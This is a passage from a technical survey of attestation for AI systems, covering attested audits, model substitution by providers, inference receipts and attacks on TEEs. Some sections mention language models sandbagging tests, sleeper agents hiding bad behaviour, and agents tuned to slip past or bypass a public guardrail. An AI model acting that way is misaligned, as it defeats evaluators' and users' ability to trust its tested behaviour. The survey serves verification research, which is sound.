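4. The program outside the sandbox receives the finished file's hash and requests an attestation of the image, the source hash and the file hash together. The host publishes it in a transparency log.

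This added 42 seconds at the start and made builds about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build the Clang compiler without changing Clang's source code or build scripts. They recommend making the first image reproducible, because the user still has to trust the compiler and the enclave's image. *Kettle* (2026) describes a later system whose own build program is reproducible.

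Imamura uses attestable builds for software whose source stays secret. His "attestable audit" has a similar name to Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, but it mainly examines program code. The developer sends the source *S* to a build program and an audit program, which run in TEEs and are both open to inspection. In simplified form, they produce:

build evidence = Sign(H(*S*), H(build settings), measurement of the finished program)

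audit evidence = Sign(H(*S*), H(build settings), H(extra inputs), audit settings, verdict)

The verifier never sees *S*, but it can compare these values:

| Value | Where it appears | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the build program | Build evidence | The value the verifier computes from the public release |
| Measurement of the audit program | Audit evidence | The value the verifier computes from the public release |
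| H(*S*) | Build evidence | H(*S*) in the audit evidence |
| H(build settings) | Build evidence | H(build settings) in the audit evidence |
| Measurement of the finished program | Build evidence | The measurement the running machine attests |

If the verifier skipped the comparison of H(*S*), the developer could submit clean code for audit and then build different code. If it skipped the last row, the developer could build the audited code and then run another program.

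For an AI model, the weights *W* take the place of *S* and need no build step. The audit evidence contains H(*W*) and a benchmark score. An open-source server attests the hash of the weights it has loaded, which must match H(*W*). Imamura only sketches this case. His prototype ran a syntax check and a security scanner on Python scripts inside SGX, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a large model on a GPU.

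These certificates describe finished work and need no nonce, so a developer can reuse one for many deployments. If the chip maker later revokes the firmware version that produced a certificate, the developer has to repeat the audit.

### Choosing which results to show

Imamura warns that developers may show only their favourable audits. Similar selective reporting has already occurred without attestation. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that one leading company had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best.

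Chance alone can make this worthwhile. Suppose that 27 models each have an even chance of getting any question right. On a test of 500 questions, their scores spread around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The highest score among the 27 will be about 54.5% on average, even though all 27 are equally good. A TEE would correctly sign that score.

Imamura proposes that relying parties specify the audit they require, instead of accepting whatever verdict the developer offers. The hospital would name the test, the version and the settings in advance. This would prevent the developer from picking an easy test afterwards, but the developer could still try 27 models on the specified test.

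Schnabl and colleagues' scheme offers better protection here, because the auditor has to encrypt the test for each new enclave and so knows how many times it has been asked to do so. In Imamura's scheme, the developer runs the audits itself. An audit program could close this gap by recording the model's hash in a public log before the test begins, so that missing results would be visible, but neither design requires this.

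*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* uses advance commitments in funding decisions. When a public agency adopts its policy, it signs the hashes of the approved model, marking scheme and prompt, and enters them in a transparency log. For each proposal, the TEE then signs a bundle containing the hashes of the submitted file and of the text given to the model, the measurement of the model and marking scheme, the output and the time. An appeal board can check that the agency used the approved configuration.

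Software outside the TEE first removes hidden instructions to the model from the proposal, so the board must also repeat that step to confirm that the agency removed nothing else. The grant-evaluation paper recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper presents a design but no prototype.

### A faithful run of a poor test

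An attested audit can show that the agreed code ran on the agreed questions and that nobody changed the score. It does not show whether the score predicts how the model will behave in a hospital, because that depends on the test.

The model's training data may have included the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaks raise scores more when the model is larger or was trained on more of the test. An enclave can keep new questions secret, but for questions that have already leaked, the hospital would need evidence about the training data, such as a Laminator program's count of training records that also appear in the test.

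A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite van der Weij and colleagues (2025), who show that language models can deliberately score below their ability. Anthropic's sleeper agent hid its bad behaviour. Comparing H(*W*) cannot detect either behaviour, because the weights are the same whether or not the model is being tested. Test prompts can also be easy to recognise. The MMLU prompts in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype end with an instruction in capital letters to answer with A, B, C or D only, which few patients or doctors would write.

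Finally, a test may cover too little. The toxicity rate in the prototype is the share of 500 replies that a small automatic classifier labelled toxic, so it leaves out any harm that the classifier misses. The Singapore institute's prompts dealt with harmful content in Singapore's context, which a general benchmark may not cover. Similarly, testing a diagnostic model on images from one manufacturer's scanners may reveal little about how it would perform at a hospital that uses another's.

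Keeping the questions secret makes this last problem harder to spot. The hospital can confirm H(*T*) but cannot read *T*, so it has to trust that the auditor and the regulator chose good questions.

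## Attesting which model answers a user, from 2024

An audited score applies to one set of weights, but the company that processes the hospital's scans can save money by running different ones. Most customers use a model through an API, which takes a request and returns an answer, so they never see the weights. A provider selling access to a 405-billion-parameter model could answer from the 70-billion version, or from a copy compressed to lower precision. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and point out that it can also happen innocently, for instance when a busy provider diverts requests to a less-used variant.

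### What the answers alone can reveal

Customers can detect crude model substitutions without the provider's help by studying the answers. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a classifier trained on text samples could distinguish different model families about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

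Other simple checks also fail to detect compression. Asking a model for its name may reveal the right family but seldom its size or precision, and a provider can change the answer with a hidden instruction. Compression also barely changes benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Cai and colleagues also compared the output of commercial services with that of their own copies of the models, always choosing the most likely next token, which should make answers repeatable. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, so a mismatch does not prove that a provider has changed the model.

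A statistical test can compare many answers from the service with answers from a copy that the auditor trusts. It calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the service, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, E is the average, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the result is close to zero.

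Suppose that every answer is a single word, and that the full model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the compressed one 60%. Two answers from the full model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the compressed model agree with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. If the service uses only the compressed model, then

MMD² = 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

If the service sends only a fifth of its requests to the compressed model, it answers "yes" 76% of the time and MMD² drops to 0.0032. In general, diverting a share *q* of the requests multiplies MMD² by *q*², so diverting a fifth makes it one twenty-fifth as large. Cai and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag an honest provider 5% of the time. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy, the test still flagged the provider only about 5% of the time. On smaller models, it usually failed to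 detect the compressed copy even when every answer came from it.

The strongest software method compares log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. These can reveal a compressed model, but they also vary with the hardware and serving software, and the auditor needs the provider to disclose them. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed disclosed none. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

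*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits services that resell access to other companies' models. It fingerprints each model using trusted endpoints, tests this method on 16 models from ten families, and estimates what share of requests a reseller has diverted. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test of whether a provider supplied the reasoning effort it charged for, without a trusted copy for comparison. It also cites work on fingerprint spoofing, in which a service imitates the patterns that auditors look for.

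These methods may protect buyers of well-known models from gross fraud. They are less useful to the hospital, which has no copy of the company's secret diagnostic model. Testing a sample of answers also cannot show which model produced a particular diagnosis. Cai and colleagues conclude that TEEs offer the most robust protection, if companies agree to use them. They measured a 2.9% loss of throughput on an H100 handling 64 requests at once.

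### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Large companies have adopted attested inference mainly to protect their users' privacy. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. In outline, the exchange works as follows:

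1. Apple publishes the software image of each production build and enters it in an append-only transparency log.
2. A server, which Apple calls a node, starts one of these images and produces signed evidence of its software and its public key.
3. The user's device checks that the log lists this software.
4. If it does, the device encrypts the request with the node's key. Otherwise it sends nothing.

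Outside researchers can inspect the images for code that stores or leaks requests. The log makes it hard for Apple to release such code secretly or against only one user, though it does not prevent the release. Apple's original announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, also requires that staff have no privileged way into a running node, even during an outage, and that nobody can widen privileged access by loading extra software. It further requires that an attacker be unable to single out a particular user's data.

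Apple originally ran the service on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud, on machines with Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple and Google keep an append-only ledger of all the hardware in this part of the service. A verifier that checks the ledger could reject a genuine chip in an attacker's building, which would help against the cuckoo attack. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

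The device verifies the identity of the node's software, and Apple uses this to support a claim about confidentiality, but makes no comparable claim about which model answers. Apple promises to publish all the binaries, but it did not mention in its 2026 announcement whether the measurements cover the weights. Even if they do, Apple decides which builds its devices accept, so a user learns that a node runs a release Apple approved, but not whether its model passed any particular test. That may be enough for Apple's users, who have bought a private service rather than a named model, but it would not be enough for the hospital.

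### How other services divide the checking

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for a similar service. Anthropic's summary, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, describes tools that keep data encrypted except inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Anthropic also wants to use these tools to protect its model weights from theft. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%.

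Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. According to the engineering reference site sysdesign-wiki, it uses a TEE, a relay that hides who sent a request, and a public ledger of software. In the site's assessment, the design loses much of its value unless organisations independent of the operator run the relay, the ledger and the attestation verifier. Google's Private AI Compute runs Google's models on its own AI chips in its own data centres, so users depend on Google for most of the system.

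Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers two ways to check its Model Vault Encrypted service. On AMD machines, a Cohere program on the customer's side appraises the evidence, following RFC 9334's background-check model. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and issues a result, following the passport model. The Intel route adds little to what the customer must trust, because Intel already vouches for the processor. The AMD route still relies on a verifier that Cohere wrote. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service aims to keep prompts and answers from the infrastructure provider, the serving software, the model's supplier and Cohere itself.

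A provider can achieve all these aims without giving the user a hash of the weights. The user's data is just as private if a cheaper model runs inside the same sealed environment. To prove which model it serves, a provider has to include the weights in the measurements and publish their reference value.

Documentation sometimes overstates what a check proves. A table in *Don't Trust, Verify*, a page by the computing company io.net, states that a valid GPU report proves that the response came from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in TEE mode, but the report alone does not link the GPU to any response. The table's other checks cover the software image, the signing key, the signature and the nonce, but not the weights.

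### Following one request through Venice

In 2026, the security specialist Juraj Bednar inspected one such service, the encrypted tier of Venice, which sells access to many AI models. The tier uses TEEs run by another company, Phala. According to Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, a program on the customer's computer checks a TDX attestation and uses the key in it to encrypt the prompt. Venice's network carries only the encrypted text. A gateway in a Phala enclave decrypts the prompt and passes it on over encrypted connections.

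| Hop | Check | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to gateway | The customer's program checks the gateway's attestation and encrypts to its key | The gateway builds its code at start-up |
| Gateway to inference router | The gateway checks the router's attestation and ties the connection to the key in it | A failed check does not stop the request |
| Router to GPU server | Bednar did not verify this hop | The measured claims leave out the serving software and the weights |

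Bednar verified the first two hops. The customer sees only the gateway's evidence and must rely on the gateway's code to check the next machine. Relying on it is reasonable if the customer can identify that code and has read it.

But the measurement does not identify the gateway's finished code. The gateway starts from a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for running programs in TEEs, and then builds its own program using files cached from earlier runs. If somebody altered those files, the gateway could run different code while its attestation still matched the expected value. Hugenroth and colleagues' attestable builds would address this by signing the finished program's hash. Venice could also ship a prebuilt program and include it in the measurement, so that any change to it would alter the reported hash.

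Other settings weaken the privacy claim. Someone may have given the enclave a key that lets an administrator log in, and the attestation does not show whether they did. The measured configuration allows public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose pieces of failed requests. The gateway records whether the next machine passed its check, but on Venice's route it lets the request through even if the machine did not pass. Separately, researchers found a relay flaw in how attested connections tie a key to a machine.

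Bednar still considers the service's claims better supported than an ordinary promise not to keep logs. He wrote one of the programs that customers use to reach the service, so he is not a neutral observer, but most of his findings count against Venice. He also reports that Andrew Miller, who runs a public registry of such services, independently reached similar conclusions.

That registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, checks providers' attestations every day and scores them on eight layers. Its verdicts also cover matters that automated checks cannot settle, such as possible back doors and how openly a provider upgrades its software. It gives NEAR AI a favourable verdict partly because the provider records each change to its software configuration on a public blockchain, which serves as a transparency log. Someone still has to examine each new version.

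### Releasing the weights only to approved software

Venice's attestation does not cover the weights. One way to tie weights to measured software is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that attests correctly. RFC 9334 earlier described this arrangement for a manufacturer that sends a secret model to a customer's device. NVIDIA now has a reference architecture for running a model on a customer's premises, in which the model's owner keeps control of the weights and the customer controls what data goes in and where the answers go.

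In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the service that holds the key, both sign it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, and Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describe the exchange:

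1. The server that wants to run the model asks the key service for a challenge *n*, which works only once.
2. The server generates a temporary key pair and obtains attestation evidence that covers *n*, its software measurement and the public key *pk*. If the manifest requires a GPU, the server includes the GPU's evidence too.
3. The key service checks the certificates, signatures, revocation lists and freshness, and looks for the measurement in the manifest.
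4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key *K* and returns it.

In simplified form, the binding is:

report data = H(*n* || *pk*)

reply = Encrypt(*pk*, *K*)

An attacker who relays another machine's evidence receives a reply that only the other machine can decrypt. The key service must already have a record of which manifest applies, because a dishonest server could otherwise supply its own manifest with valid signatures. The server must also renew its permission regularly, and if it doesn't, it must stop answering and erase the key.

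OPAQUE's public demonstration tests only the decision in step 3. The key service returns a placeholder key for a request with an approved measurement, then refuses a request with a changed measurement because it is not on the list. The demonstration runs in one ordinary Python program, with simulated attestation evidence and no model weights. A suite of 91 other checks passes, but it uses made-up certificate roots and does not verify GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public tests support the claim that the logic works as written, but customers have to test the hardware protection on their own machines.

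The manifest mainly protects the builder. If the diagnostic company let the hospital run the model on its own servers, the company could use the manifest to keep the weights secret. The hospital would benefit too, because it would control the machine and could compare the weights named in the manifest with those in the audit. But releasing a key shows only that approved software was able to decrypt the weights, not that it used them for a given answer. As Siddique notes, approved software could also have a function that exports the weights.

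### A signed receipt for each answer

The hospital wants evidence about individual scans. Sharif (2026) proposes a framework for such evidence and says that no production system signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a narrower format that leaves out the training data. He published one version as an Internet-Draft in March and a revision in July. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and this one remains a work in progress.

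Software in the TEE signs one receipt per request with its own key, *sk*_r. In simplified form:

receipt = Sign(*sk*_r, (H(*W*), H(request), H(answer), H(quote), measurements, nonce, other fields))

The signature covers every field, 16 of them required and two optional. It shows that the holder of the key reported those values, but not that the values are true. Tsyrulnikov's July version therefore sorts the fields by whether anyone else can check them.

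| Fields | What the hospital can compare them with |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and answer | The scan it sent and the answer it received |
| Nonce | The number it sent |
| Hash of the weights | The hash in the audit |
| Hash of the quote; software measurements | The quote itself, once a verifier has checked it |
| Model name and version, time, running time, memory used, sequence number, security mode and other labels | Nothing independent |

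The hash of the weights is harder to verify than the hash of the scan, which the hospital can recompute to detect a false value. The hospital can compare the reported H(*W*) with the audited one, but a dishonest program could copy the audited hash into its receipts while running another model. In his March version, Tsyrulnikov called the field the cryptographic binding between a receipt and a model. In his July version, he explained that the field alone does not prove that the server loaded or ran those weights. As with an attested load, the hospital has to rely on the measured software to hash the file it uses.

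A verifier must also check that the signing key belongs to the measured software. Otherwise an attacker could sign a receipt on one machine and present it with another machine's quote. The March version recommends putting the public key in the quote but leaves the method to each deployment. The July version requires this binding for any receipt offered as evidence of a TEE, and specifies exactly how to construct it on AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. On TDX, the 64-byte report data field holds a SHA-512 hash of the receipt key, a nonce and several other values.

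The security mode deserves little weight when the software itself signs it, because any program can label itself "production". The July version tells verifiers not to count that value in a receipt's favour, and to use the field only to reject receipts that honest software has marked "evaluation". The working group behind a related standard had earlier removed a similar field because a device's statement about its own security proves nothing.

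A receipt can pass all these checks without showing that the attested state still held when the scan arrived, because the server usually obtains its quote when it starts. H(*W*) identifies the stored file, but the serving software may compress the weights after loading them. The receipt covers the main processor's TEE but not the GPU's, which the hospital would have to check separately. A nonce shows that an answer is fresh only to the party that chose the nonce, so a later auditor cannot use it to date the answer. An auditor also cannot tell whether the company has withheld some receipts. Tsyrulnikov suggests a transparency log for both problems but does not specify one.

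Receipts can also leak answers. If the diagnostic service returns only "tumour" or "no tumour", anyone who obtains a receipt can hash both phrases and see which hash matches the one in the receipt. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the answer before hashing it, but the hospital then needs that value to check its own receipt.

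## Attesting what happens while a model runs

Tsyrulnikov's receipts rely on a quote that the server usually obtained at start-up, perhaps weeks before the hospital's scan arrived. If an intruder took over the software on the second day, the quote would still verify, because the processor takes the launch measurement only once.

A TEE keeps the host out of the virtual machine's memory, but *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that attackers can still exploit bugs in the software running inside the virtual machine.

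Chantasantitam and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this gap between loading and running. An attacker can overwrite the weights after the program has hashed them, or redirect the program so that the answer does not come from the attested model. The attacker can also corrupt the router, the software that picks a model for each request when several share a virtual machine. The evidence may then correctly list both a large and a small model even though the small one answers every request. Spoczynski and Melara add that memory errors and malicious devices could change weights in GPU memory after a check.

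TDX's run-time registers do not close the gap, because they record only what software adds to them. *Sentry* (2025) authenticates models and data as they enter GPU memory. This is later than most checks but still happens during loading. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for language models on users' own devices, tests a few selected layers at intervals while the model generates text, and the device resets if a test fails. This gives recent evidence about the weights, as the first of Guttman and Coker's principles requires, but does not tie the weights to a particular answer.

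### Proof of execution on small devices

In 2008, Flicker could already tie an output to one run of a program on an ordinary computer. Later work has mostly concerned microcontrollers, the cheap chips in sensors and medical devices, which have a few kilobytes of memory and often no operating system. In *APEX*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2020) explain that ordinary attestation does not show whether the measured program ever ran, or whether it produced the reported output. Malware could run its own program, store a false sensor reading, and then copy the approved program into place just before the measurement, so that the hash would be correct.

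A proof of execution must show that the named program ran from start to finish after the verifier requested it, and that nothing else wrote its output. APEX does this with a small circuit that monitors the processor and controls a one-bit flag, EXEC, which no software can write.

1. The verifier names a program and sends a challenge *n*.
2. When the processor reaches the program's first instruction, the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
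3. The circuit sets EXEC to 0 if anything interrupts the program, or changes its code or output before the attestation is complete. Only a new run from the first instruction can set it back to 1.
4. Code in read-only memory derives a one-time key *k*ₙ from the device's secret key and *n*, then computes the proof.
5. The verifier, which holds the same secret key, computes the value it expects for EXEC = 1 and compares the two.

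In simplified form:

proof = MAC(*k*ₙ, (program, output, their memory addresses, EXEC))

In the malware example, copying the approved program into place changes the code after the run, so EXEC drops to 0. On the test chip, the circuit used about 2% more registers and 12% more logic.

The proof does not show that the program is free of bugs. An earlier version of the work, *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019), excludes attacks that feed a program input designed to exploit its flaws, and expects the verifier to look for such flaws beforehand. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) likewise notes that APEX alone does not protect against attacks that divert a running program.

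### EVOLVE, step by step

Servers have no circuit like APEX's. A confidential virtual machine has one boundary around all its contents, so using that boundary to separate two models would require two virtual machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore designed EVOLVE, which provides proofs of execution in software, and built a prototype on Intel TDX. One virtual machine holds several operations, each consisting of a model and the code that runs it.

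1. Rewriting. Before deployment, a compiler add-on changes the application so that it asks a monitor to carry out its memory writes. The add-on also routes indirect calls through the monitor. These are calls to a function whose address the program works out only while running. Writes to local variables and calls to fixed functions stay as they were.
2. Launch. Each operation has a fixed range of memory addresses, as do the input, the output, the monitor and the execution status. The monitor is part of the virtual firmware, so TDX measures it at launch. The firmware then measures the rewritten application.
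3. Request. The user sends the name of an operation, an input and a challenge. The monitor stores the input, authorises that operation alone, and assigns any shared library code to it for the duration of the run.
4. Execution. At each write or indirect call, the monitor works out which code made the request and checks it against the address ranges.
5. Report. When the operation ends, the monitor puts the input, output, execution status and challenge into the report data, and TDX produces a signed quote.
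6. Verification. The user checks the signature, the software measurements, the challenge and the status.

APEX's single bit becomes four flags, and the user should reject the answer unless all four are 1.

| Flag | Initial value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the monitor starts the requested operation |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the operation returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | Becomes 0 after a forbidden write |
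| Indirect calls | 1 | Becomes 0 after a forbidden call |

Suppose the output occupies addresses 900 to 909 and the flags 910 to 919. The full diagnostic model occupies 4000 to 4999, a smaller model 5000 to 5999, and a shared library 6000 to 6999. The hospital has requested the full model.

| Code that makes the write | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4210, full model | 905, output | Allowed |
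| 6050, shared library | 905, output | Allowed, because the library is assigned to the full model |
| 5120, smaller model | 905, output | Memory-write flag becomes 0 |
| 4210, full model | 912, flags | Blocked, and memory-write flag becomes 0 |

For the third case, Chantasantitam and colleagues state in their main text that the monitor blocks the write, but the protocol in their appendix allows it. Either way, the hospital sees the 0 and rejects the answer. The host could also alter the request on its way in, but the stored input includes the choice of model, so the hospital would find the wrong choice in the report.

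EVOLVE therefore handles misrouted requests well but overwritten weights less well. Its published rules protect the input, output, monitor and flags but do not mention the weights. If the weights are in writable memory, faulty code could change them and leave all four flags at 1. A specially made scan could also exploit a flaw in the full model's own code to make it write a wrong answer, and the monitor would allow that write because it comes from the authorised operation.

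### What EVOLVE costs and what its proofs cover

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and small neural networks.

| Time relative to the same model without EVOLVE | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request, average | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |
| Running the model only | No measurable change to 2.78 times | 1.19 to 6.95 times |

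Most of the trees needed 2 to 4 microseconds per answer, while producing the report data took about 21 microseconds with or without EVOLVE. That fixed time makes the average slowdown for whole requests look small. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so networks that do little arithmetic between writes slow down most. The largest absolute increase was 1.9 milliseconds.

The paper also calls the end-to-end overhead negligible, but that comparison includes about 2.5 seconds spent starting the virtual machine and loading the application. For a server that starts once and then answers thousands of requests, the figures in the table are more relevant.

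The team used the proof language F\* to verify the small functions that make the monitor's decisions. One function determines whether an address *a* lies in a protected range, and the proof guarantees that it answers yes exactly when

start ≤ *a* < end

for at least one range. Other proofs guarantee that the status passes only if all four flags equal exactly 1, and that packing the report cannot turn a failed flag into a passing one.

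These proofs do not cover the Rust code in the monitor that collects the addresses, passes them to the verified functions and acts on the results. The guarantees also depend on the F\* tools, the translation to C and the C compiler. EVOLVE relies on the processor to protect return addresses from tampering, since the monitor uses them to identify the code that made each write. Its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks.

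### The distance to a large model on GPUs

The largest model in the tests took up 29 megabytes. One of the neural networks classified breast tumours from 30 measurements, using a single hidden layer of 31 neurons. All the models ran on the main processor, directly on the virtual firmware without an operating system.

A large language model needs GPUs, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system kernel. Routing the kernel's writes through the monitor would be slow, and the kernel could rearrange the memory layout that EVOLVE's fixed address ranges depend on. The monitor also cannot detect writes made by the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

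*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) applies control-flow attestation to GPUs. The device records the path a program took, and a verifier compares it with a map of permitted paths. A GPU runs thousands of threads, but it executes them in groups of 32 that normally follow the same path, so WarpGuard records one entry per group. It also records which GPU program the main processor launched, and from where. In the paper's example, an attacker makes a robot run a different but genuine model that reports "no obstacle" for most images. Every hash is on the approved list, but the launch record shows that the wrong program was launched at that point.

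On a small NVIDIA board, eight image-processing models ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard recorded every block of code, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded only function calls. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available hardware for this kind of tracing, though similar hardware on CPUs keeps the overhead below 5%.

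The prototype is also incomplete. It prints the launch records for a person to inspect, and it identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash that does not resist deliberate collisions. WarpGuard trusts the operating system and does not cover attacks that change only data in the GPU, so it would miss altered weights or a swap between two versions of a model that use the same GPU programs.

### A public filter around a private agent

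EVOLVE's users have to know which software measurement to expect. Developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model plans tasks and operates other software) often keep their code and instructions secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation alone cannot show users that secret code deserves their trust. Imamura raised the same difficulty about secret software.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* attests only the part that the developer can publish. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, actions or answers for safety. The developer puts the filter in an open-source wrapper program, starts the wrapper in a TEE, and then loads the private agent into it. The agent's messages have to pass through the wrapper. For a question *x* and an answer *r*, the evidence in simplified form is

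σ = Sign(*sk*, (*m*, H(*x*, *r*)))

where *m* is the measurement of the wrapper and *sk* belongs to the TEE platform. The user computes the expected *m* from the public code, hashes the question and answer, and checks the signature. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the agent stays private.

The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave with GPT-5.1 as its language model. They tried two filters: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

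| Task | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answering the same prompts | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answering the same prompts | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds. The times varied widely between prompts, so the percentages are rough. The enclave also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the whole system has to fit in memory.

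The researchers then simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification caught every attempt.

| Change | What failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the filter's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | Hash | 100 of 100 |

These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but they do not include an agent that attacks the wrapper from inside. The paper warns that an agent able to run commands in the enclave might bypass the filter, and suggests restricting the private part to text instructions.

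Two choices in the prototype weaken its evidence further. Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 both ran on outside services, so the attestation covers the wrapper's request to a service but not the model that the service used. The user therefore still faces the problem of model substitution that Cai and colleagues studied. A demonstration on the messaging app Telegram also left the question out of the hash, so a developer could present a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

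Even with these gaps closed, the evidence would show only that the filter ran. On prompts from ToxicChat, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.59). A user who receives an attested answer cares more about what the filter lets through, and 13% of the examples Llama Guard judged safe were unsafe. Loki did worse by this measure, as 26% of what it accepted as factual was not.

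These error rates apply only if nobody is trying to fool the filter. A dishonest developer can fool it easily, because the filter has to be public for users to verify it. The developer can run a private copy, try different instructions until the agent's harmful answers pass, and then deploy that agent with valid evidence for every answer. The paper's example is a financial news agent that misleads its users this way.

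The researchers therefore say that proof-of-guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They advise users to accept only filters that the research community has tested and recommends, because few users could judge a filter from its code.

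## How attestations have been forged and redirected, 2018 to 2026

A user who checks the evidence for an attested guardrail, or any other evidence described so far, assumes that genuine hardware signed it and that it describes the machine at the other end of the connection. Researchers have broken both assumptions. An attacker who steals a signing key can produce false evidence, such as a report on software that never ran. In a relay attack, such as the cuckoo attack, the attacker misleads a verifier about one machine by forwarding a true report on another. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but relayed evidence may be signed with a key that nobody has reason to revoke.

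### Foreshadow and Intel's recovery

In August 2018 Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published *Foreshadow*, an attack on SGX that needed no physical access. To save time, a processor runs instructions before it has finished checking whether the program may read the data they use. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but traces of the data stay in its cache, a small, fast memory. The researchers recovered enclave data from these traces, including the private key that Intel's Quoting Enclave used to sign attestations.

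Anyone with that key could put any MRENCLAVE value in a quote, even if no enclave was running. Intel's EPID signatures hid which processor had signed, so one compromised machine cast doubt on all the others.

Intel had designed SGX to recover from such flaws. It released new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, to fix the leak. It also raised the processor's security version and issued new signing keys to updated machines, so that verifiers could trust quotes from those machines again and reject quotes from the rest. The update could not protect secrets that customers had already sent to a fake enclave.

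### Keys read from the memory bus

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 have no such repair. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the rest of the server. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two attacks worked on an older generation of its server processors that uses DDR4 memory, and the third extended the method to newer processors that use DDR5.

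| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the interposer does | Records memory traffic | Makes two addresses lead to one memory location | Records memory traffic |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker gains | Key that signs SGX quotes | Secrets from protected memory | Key that certifies the signers of SGX and TDX quotes |

The WireTap figure comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the Battering RAM figure comes from Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their *TEE.fail* set-up from second-hand parts, and they note that earlier work had put the cost of a comparable one at about $170,000.

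All three attacks exploit deterministic memory encryption. In simplified form, the processor computes

ciphertext = Encrypt(*K*, address, data)

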